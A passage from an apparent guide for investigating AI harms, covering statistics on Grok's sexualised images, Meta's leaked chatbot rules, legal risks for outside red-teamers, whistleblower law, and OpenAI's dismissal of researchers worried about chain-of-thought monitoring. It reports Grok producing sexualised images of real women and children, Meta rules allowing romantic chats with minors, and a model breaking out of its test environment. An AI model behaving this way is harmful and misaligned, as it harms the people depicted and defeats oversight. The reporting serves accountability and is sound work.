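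Outsiders also struggle to tell which part of a product produced a result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a closed system gives no answer, they can't tell whether a separate filter caught the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut the answer short. Developers can also attack the testing itself. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Testers who publish all their prompts at least let readers judge whether an ordinary user might have typed them, though some prompts are too dangerous to publish.

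A chat log from a user or their family may be the only record of a private conversation that anyone outside the company can get. Screenshots are easy to crop or forge. An export of the whole account shows what came before the worst messages and is much harder to dispute, especially if the reporter watches the family download it. The developer has its own copy and could expose a forgery, but privacy obligations may prevent it from discussing a genuine log. Even a complete log can't show what else was going on in the person's life.

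Reporters like court filings partly because American law usually gives them some protection from libel suits if they report a filing fairly and accurately. But a complaint gives only one side's account. Internal records and sworn testimony are more useful, but they come later, and many cases settle before anyone outside sees them. Public-records requests apply to public bodies, which are sometimes affected by an incident. A reporter could ask the Philadelphia police for the messages in which Anthropic explained the false murder tip, though the department might withhold records from an open investigation.

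### Counting Grok's images

Public outputs are the easiest evidence to count. Users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, can ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter a photograph, and Grok's account posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress real women and children. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

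The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

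The estimate is simple to check. Dividing 12,995 by 20,000 gives a share of 64.975%. CCDH's published totals imply that it multiplied this share by about 4,621,000 images, which gives its estimate of 3,002,712. A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer, and the usual formula for a 95% interval shows how different:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share in the sample and n is the number of images sampled. With p at 0.64975 and n at 20,000, the margin is about two thirds of a percentage point. The interval therefore runs from 64.3% to 65.6%, or from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million images, so chance could have moved the estimate by about 1%. For sexualised images of children, the share is 0.505% and the margin is about 0.1 percentage points. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 therefore has an interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and chance could have moved it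 by nearly 20%.

These intervals cover only random sampling error, and other uncertainties matter more for the larger estimate. One is the total number of images. If Grok posted at its December rate on 29 and 30 December, the *Times* count implies about 4.5 million images for CCDH's period, up to 3% fewer than CCDH used. That would lower the estimate by as many as 100,000 images, about three times the sampling margin.

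The definition matters much more. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, ran both on 525,000 images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. With samples this large, chance can't explain the gap of 24 percentage points between this estimate and CCDH's. The *Times* counted only images of women and called its estimate conservative, while CCDH also counted images of men and children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's definition also covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, which would include Musk's bikini picture.

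A third sample helps explain the gap. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found a person in 94% of the Grok images it collected. Of those images, 55% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of these were of women. Multiplying the three figures shows that about 42% of all the images were of women in minimal attire, almost the same as the *Times* figure. The two groups sampled different days and measured slightly different things, but the match suggests that much of the difference between 41% and 65% comes from who and what CCDH chose to count.

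CCDH's figure also can't show how many images were made without consent, because CCDH did not look at users' prompts and so couldn't separate altered photographs of real women from pictures of people who don't exist. Some accounts of the study leave out this distinction. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million non-consensual, and the headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls them deepfakes. Three million isn't a count of victims either, since one woman could appear in hundreds of images. On the other hand, the sample left out everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

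Neither X nor xAI responded to the *Times*. A company that wanted to contest the estimate would probably start with the swimwear.

Repeated samples can also show whether a company's fix worked. X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on about 8 January and tightened its rules again the following week. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The safeguards evidently had some effect, but on 20 January Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals.

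### Labelling errors and rare categories

CCDH used an AI tool to help sort its 20,000 images. Such tools make mistakes, and false positives distort the count of a rare category far more than that of a common one.

Suppose the tool wrongly flags one in every 200 images that don't belong in a category. About 7,000 images in the sample were not sexualised, so the tool would wrongly add about 35 of them to a count of nearly 13,000, which hardly matters. But about 19,900 images were not sexualised images of children, so the same error rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them, nearly as many as CCDH's entire count of 101.

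The table shows how much of each estimate would remain after removing false alarms, if the tool missed nothing and nobody checked its results. The error rates are invented, and CCDH's actual rates may have been much lower.

| Images wrongly flagged | All sexualised images | Sexualised images of children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,003,000 | 23,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001,000 | 18,700 |
| 1 in 400 | 2,999,000 | 11,800 |
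| 1 in 200 | 2,995,000 | 200 |

People can remove most false alarms by looking at every flagged image, which would not take long for 101 images. CCDH used human reviewers, and its spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed, representative" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. If reviewers checked all 101 images, the main remaining doubt is how well anyone can judge age from a picture, particularly of someone who may not exist.

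Checking flagged images doesn't find the ones the tool missed. If the tool caught only half of the sexualised images of children, the true total would be nearer 47,000. A small random check wouldn't help much either. AI Forensics checked 100 images by hand to confirm its figures for minimal attire, which is reasonable for something that appears in half of all images. But if a category makes up only 0.5% of images, as in CCDH's estimate, a random sample of 100 would contain an average of 0.5 images from it.

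A group that uses AI to label its data should publish both precision and recall for each category, because a combined score, called F1, can hide a large difference between them. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the tool flagged. *A Home for Hate*, a report on antisemitic posts on X, gives an F1 of 0.85 for the AI model that labelled 679,584 posts as antisemitic, and acknowledges that some of those labels are wrong. If precision were 75% and recall 98%, the F1 would be 0.85 and the true number of antisemitic posts would be about 520,000. If the two figures were swapped, the F1 would be the same, but the true number would be about 888,000.

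### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

An internal document can sometimes show whether a company meant to allow certain outputs, which counting them can't. On 14 August 2025, the news agency Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz that drew on a leaked set of rules for Meta's chatbots. One was about a retiree whom a Meta chatbot had invited to New York and who never returned home, and the other was about the rules themselves.

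The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot responses were acceptable, Horwitz said in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. Under these rules, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, make up medical facts, and write arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

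Reuters reviewed the document and questioned Meta earlier in August, and Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. This is about the strongest authentication a reporter can get, because Meta knew whether the document was real and confirming it was against the company's interests. If Meta had refused to comment, Reuters would have needed other support, such as a second employee who recognised the text.

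Meta also told Reuters that, after receiving the questions, it had removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples "were and are erroneous", according to an account of the story on Webull, an investment platform. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the document, as quoted in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Perhaps nobody who approved the 200 pages had read every example. If so, Meta's approval process had failed, and the public had reason to know that too.

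The document proves what Meta's rules permitted, but not how often the chatbots did these things or whether any particular child had such a conversation. Reporters could have looked into that by repeatedly testing the chatbots from accounts registered to teenagers, or by collecting chat logs from families. Senator Edward Markey did not wait for such evidence before citing the story to the company in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*.

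Companies have some good reasons to keep such rules confidential. The rules are full of borderline examples, and a user who knows exactly where the line is can stay just inside it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the secrecy of Meta's document understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best guides to how these systems are likely to behave. A company could publish the principles and keep the worked examples private. If Meta had done so, somebody might have objected to the rule about children much sooner.

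### The legal risks of testing

Unlike a reporter who reads a leaked document, a tester uses the developer's systems, and she has usually agreed to terms of service that forbid much of what she needs to do. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited users from getting round safety guardrails, although it is hard to find out whether a guardrail works without trying to get past it.

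The most immediate risk for outside testers is losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works repeatedly lost his account without warning or explanation. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the tester's credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect people's anonymity, so readers can't check them. They also acknowledge that talking to people who do this research leaves out anyone too worried to start.

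Platforms can also cut researchers off from public outputs. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on such images by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems. Musk had already sued CCDH over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and the dismissal was under appeal in January 2026.

Two American laws create most of the legal risk for testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and a developer could argue that a tester who manipulated its model did this. It is uncertain how well that argument would work against someone who only typed prompts. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. Violating either law can also lead to criminal charges. In 2022,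 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but it defined such research as work on security flaws, so a researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be sure that the policy covers her.

In many places it is a crime to produce or keep sexual images of children for any purpose, including testing an AI system, so nobody should try to reproduce the ones Grok made. Someone who finds such an image should report it to the police or a recognised hotline and not keep a copy.

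Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not penalise these researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, or suspended researchers could appeal to an independent reviewer.

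Developers can object that anyone caught extracting dangerous material will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards. That works well enough for lawsuits, since a court can take its time, but less well for account suspensions, because a company may have only minutes to stop someone extracting instructions for a weapon, and a later review can't take the instructions back. Approving researchers in advance deals with this better, though companies could choose partners who would exclude their critics, a danger Longpre and colleagues recognise. A company's promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts would not bind a prosecutor.

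*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, took the idea further by calling for protections for researchers, a standard for reporting flaws, and infrastructure to coordinate the response, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The institute has long campaigned for similar protection for people who study social media. Coordination would have been useful in the Irregular cases, in which one testing firm's mistake affected several developers. A tester who reports a flaw to one company has no easy way to warn the others.

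After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI adopted part of it by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear, and a reporter or an NGO might not count as academic. At that time, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours covered only traditional security research, and each company reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Companies change their terms often, so this survey from March 2024 can't show which developers protect testers in late 2026. A tester should read each product's current terms and save a dated copy. Where they are unclear, she can ask for permission in writing, though doing so reveals her plans to the company.

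### Decisions before publication

Reuters got both a confirmation and a rule change from Meta by asking questions before it published. A useful request for comment states the specific claims, gives enough detail for the company to check them and sets a deadline. For an estimate like CCDH's, this means sending the definition, the sampling method and the counts. The investigator should save all the evidence before sending the request. The developer has a right of reply but no right to approve the story, and it can't delay publication by staying silent. The *Times* published its story and reported that X and xAI had not responded.

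The investigator also has to decide how long to give the company to fix the problem before publishing. Security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it, because publication could teach attackers how to use it. That reason didn't apply to Grok, which posted 4.4 million images in nine days to an audience that already knew how to make more. Waiting 90 days would have spared X some embarrassment without helping the women in the pictures. When a harm is already public, a day or two for a reply is usually enough. When the flaw is still hidden, the investigator can agree on a publication date with the company and extend it only if the company shows progress.

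People who have been harmed should have a say in how they appear in coverage. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised image of herself with "Immediately delete this". Her reply was public, but she had not agreed to appear in a newspaper, and the *Times* quoted her without naming her. Engadget named a Swedish minister and described what Grok had done to her picture. Her case showed that the abuse reached senior politicians, but the description also exposed her humiliation to more people.

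Chat logs need even more care. The person who hands one over should know that publication is permanent and that the company may respond by citing other parts of the conversation. If the user has died, relatives may disagree about what to release. The log may also contain secrets about friends who don't know the log exists.

Some details are too dangerous to print, such as the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, a method of suicide, or anything that would help someone build a weapon. The investigator can give these to the developer and to an independent expert, who can then state publicly whether the finding holds up. But a developer can dismiss a result that readers can't check. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who aren't sure what they may release sometimes share their findings only with close contacts, so the public hears about the problem late. Once the developer has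 fixed the flaw, there is less reason to keep the wording secret, but it may still work on another company's model.

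## Working with employees who want to speak

Most outside testers can examine only what a company has released. A few evaluate models before release under an agreement with the developer, but the developer decides how much they see. Neither group can count on seeing test results the company withheld, or the meeting where managers decided to launch anyway. Employees sometimes see both, as well as internal security practices that outsiders can't discover by querying a model. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report that NDTV carried, that anyone who could access the company's code could also see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work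 elsewhere under strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Employees may also know when a company first had signs of a harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents could read the conversations, but they couldn't see how OpenAI's software had classified them. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups wrote that the company's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, and that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting them outside the company. The groups think such a report might have saved him, though nobody can know whether it would have.

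Insiders can also be wrong, because most see only one part of a large company. An engineer whose warning went unanswered may not know that another team was already working on the problem. An intermediary should ask her what she saw herself and what she heard from colleagues or inferred.

### Where an employee can take a concern

The table applies to an employee in California in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state, and SB 53 is its law on frontier AI developers. The entries on exposure and effect are rough judgements.

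| Route | Legal protection | Risk of exposure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channels | SB 53 protects some safety staff who report grave dangers to a manager or a colleague able to investigate | High in person; lower through an anonymous channel, unless the details point to her | The quickest repair if managers agree; possibly none if they don't |
| The board | Unclear for a direct approach, though directors of large developers must receive anonymous reports | High, because directors tend to ask executives about what they hear | Can overrule executives, but depends on them for information |
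| A regulator | The strongest: SB 53 names the state attorney general and federal authorities | Low at first; rises when the agency asks the company about something few people knew | Can often demand documents; usually slow |
| A legislator | Uncertain; the pending federal bill would cover Congress | Depends on how discreet the legislator's staff are | Public letters and hearings, sometimes a bill |
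| An NGO | None specific to AI | Depends on the group's precautions | Advice, and introductions to lawyers, officials or reporters |
| A reporter | None under SB 53 or the federal bill; some in the EU | High if the story contains details that few people knew | Can force a quick response, but also starts a search for the source |

Raising a concern inside the company first gives managers a chance to fix the problem, and it strengthens a later complaint because the employee can show that managers knew. But it also identifies her to them, so if a newspaper reports the same concern months later, she will be the first person they suspect. An employee who might later want to speak anonymously should get advice before raising anything under her own name.

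### The law in December 2026

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or use a contract to prevent such a report. The law protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief and reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

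The law covers few people and few dangers. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors, as well as a product engineer who comes across a danger by chance. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in a few dozen teenagers would probably not meet that threshold.

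Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The state also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a clause-by-clause analysis of the federal bill. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason for the punishment.

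The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers people who go to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or if the authorities have failed to act in time. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs its own reporting channel. The directive protects only people who report a suspected breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a known danger may count as a breach. An employee in San Francisco would probably find the directive hard to use against an American employer, because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

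The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. An employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report. A worker who suffered retaliation could win their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days.

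In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent before the Senate went into recess. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Senate with a new Democratic majority.

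### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. LawAI quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch illustrate the problem with the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could break out of its test environment and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether current American law would have protected her. Running a test that might go wrong is often legal, even though breaking into another company's computers may be illegal.

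The federal bill would partly close this gap because it covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that federal employees have had for decades. But Gitau and colleagues found that the bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, so an employee would need grounds to believe both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had held one meeting about the problem could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the condition about the company's response. Without that change, the bill would leave much of the gap open.

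Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the bill but criticise it on three other points. One is that it helps an employee only after she has spoken. She may stay quiet because of a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that she doesn't know is unenforceable. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting in this way. The SEC already treats imposing an NDA that impedes reports to the agency as a violation in itself, and in 2024 one such case led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies.

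They also object that the bill covers only people a company pays. Academics and outside testers may discover a danger during work a developer invited them to do, and the developer can respond by withdrawing their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Developers might answer that they'd then grant less access, since a tester could call any later decision to end the arrangement retaliation. This is a real drawback, though the developer would win such a case if it could show an ordinary reason for its decision.

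Their remaining criticism concerns equity (shares or similar rights in the company). Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left out equity, double back pay for one year would be about $480,000 to $620,000. An engineer who lost $2 million in unvested equity would get back less than a third of that amount. Courts might include equity, but there is little case law, and an employee has to decide whether to speak without knowing whether a court would include it.

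The bill doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to public disclosures when official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. Their proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets or technical details that could help someone build a weapon. An employee who honestly misjudged a danger could therefore publish something that nobody could take back. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting public warnings but not the publication of dangerous technical details. Gitau and colleagues would also protect employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

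### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. Employees who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, so people leaving had little idea what those before them had done.

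Vox, an American news site, revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, the company had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from their promises of silence, unless the promise was mutual.

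Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat was enough to keep people quiet. The Government Accountability Office later reached the same finding about NDAs in general. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help. Press coverage worked partly because the documents were easy to understand and hard to dispute, and because OpenAI could fix most of the problem with a letter. The coverage also depended on someone being willing to give up a fortune. According to LawAI, the controversy helped persuade lawmakers that employees of AI companies needed new protection. The federal bill followed a year later.

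### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 they worried about losing access to models' "chain of thought", the notes in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers read these notes to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's staff used them to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Some people at AI companies were discussing designs for new models that would reason for longer but write less down. *The Wall Street Journal* reconstructed what happened next in an article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

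In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was also working with Greenblatt, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had hired Greenblatt to help examine the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

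On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. It confirmed the dismissals on 1 October without naming the researchers, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026).

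OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a 9 October note in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found more than the researchers had described in public. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

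The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company has never told them in writing what information they mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak says a manager attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave no examples. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says managers told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

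All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also deny being The Information's source. Greenblatt told the *Journal* that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved or what the further breach of trust was. It generally keeps employment matters private, and a precise answer might reveal the information it wants to protect. It may also have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024. He later said the reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi notes that Aschenbrenner knew exactly which act OpenAI had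 held against him, and that this made the company look worse.

The public record doesn't show which side is right. The Information's story gave OpenAI good reason to investigate, and the deleted messages might have supported either account. The evidence that OpenAI had authorised the researchers' outside contacts comes mostly from the researchers. The company could still give each of them a specific written reason in confidence, which would protect their privacy and let them answer it. Its lawyers may not want to create a document that a court could later see.

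Even if the researchers are right about the motive, they might not have a strong legal claim. Balesni could argue that SB 53 protected his conversation with a senior executive, if he reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not protect reports to a researcher at a nonprofit, so it would not cover his contact with Greenblatt. Balesni raised the matter in August, so OpenAI would have had to prove its reasons if his warning qualified and the federal bill were law with the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues recommend.

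Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and the colleagues he mentions are anonymous. Still, the effect he describes is plausible, since three people who spoke openly lost their jobs and nobody has told their colleagues why. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would protect the company's secrets better than fear, which also discourages conversations the company says it wants.

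### The developers' case for confidentiality

On 13 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charges are not proof of guilt, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

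Developers that fear theft have good reason to limit who sees a design and to investigate when one leaks. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In July, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached OpenAI's main code store. They reported the break-in to OpenAI, which a thief would not have done. A stolen design can save a rival years of failed experiments, and a company can't take back the knowledge once a competitor or foreign government has it.

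That argument is weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, because the regulator can be bound to keep a secret. An employee can also often describe a danger without explaining the technology behind it, as Balesni says he did when he removed company secrets from his proposal. The dispute over chain of thought is a harder case because the danger was the design itself. Anyone who warned the public that a new model hid more of its reasoning would also have told competitors something about how it worked, so a lawyer or a regulator is a better first contact for such a warning than a reporter.

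Security can also suffer when employees keep quiet. According to Reuters, some OpenAI staff began warning about weak security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details of GPT-4. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security.

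### Protecting a source

Tighter security makes anonymous disclosure more dangerous because fewer people can see each document. Suppose 2,000 employees can open a code repository, 25 received a memo about it, and four attended a meeting about the memo. A story based only on the code has up to 2,000 possible sources. Quoting the memo reduces that to 25, and also describing the meeting reduces it to at most four. Before publication, a reporter should go through this count with the source and leave out any detail that lowers the number without adding much to the story.

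The reporter should also share the source's name with as few people as possible, ideally only one editor, and keep it out of notes, calendars and shared files. NGOs should do the same, particularly if several staff work on a case. In California, courts can't hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to identify a source. This protection generally doesn't extend to NGO staff, and it doesn't stop a company from searching its own systems.

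An employee should never contact an outsider from a work laptop, a work account or the office network. She should also avoid looking up documents she doesn't need for her job. Companies can keep records of searches, and the filing against Alfozan describes what he looked for with an internal AI tool. A personal phone is safer, but OpenAI's investigators asked the researchers to unlock their phones, and an employee who refuses may lose her job anyway.

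Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use as a reason for the dismissals. Keeping messages leaves proof of the contact, but deleting them may make an employee look as if she had something to hide. Deleting messages can also be illegal once a lawsuit or an official investigation has begun. People who speak to outsiders as part of their job should use a channel that the company has approved in writing.

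Documents need as much care as messages. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed it. Investigators found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Companies can also vary the wording of a memo slightly for each recipient, so that a leaked copy shows whose it was. To confirm a document with a company, a reporter can read out its main claims instead of sending the file, and can publish a summary instead of a scan.

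Legal advice is most useful before the employee has copied or sent anything. What she tells her own lawyer is normally confidential. A 2016 federal law also protects people from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so the lawyer needs to find out early whether she suspects a violation.

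The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, connects insiders with specialist lawyers, often for free, and offers grants for their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets an employee anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. She might learn that what alarmed her is normal practice, or that it is worse than she thought. The service can't guarantee her anonymity if an expert could work out from her question which company and project she works on.

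A company may blame someone else even when a reporter protects a source. If Korbak, Balesni and Wang are telling the truth, whoever spoke to The Information may still work at OpenAI. The Information could not easily clear the three, because each person it ruled out would leave the company with fewer suspects.

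## Access by agreement: outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within an AI developer's offices or systems under an access agreement. She can read records that a reporter would see only if somebody leaked them. In return, the company gets a say in what she examines and publishes. It usually keeps a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from her published report. Most of the agreements that became public in 2026 involved METR, the nonprofit that examined the attack on Hugging Face.

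### What an agreement has to settle

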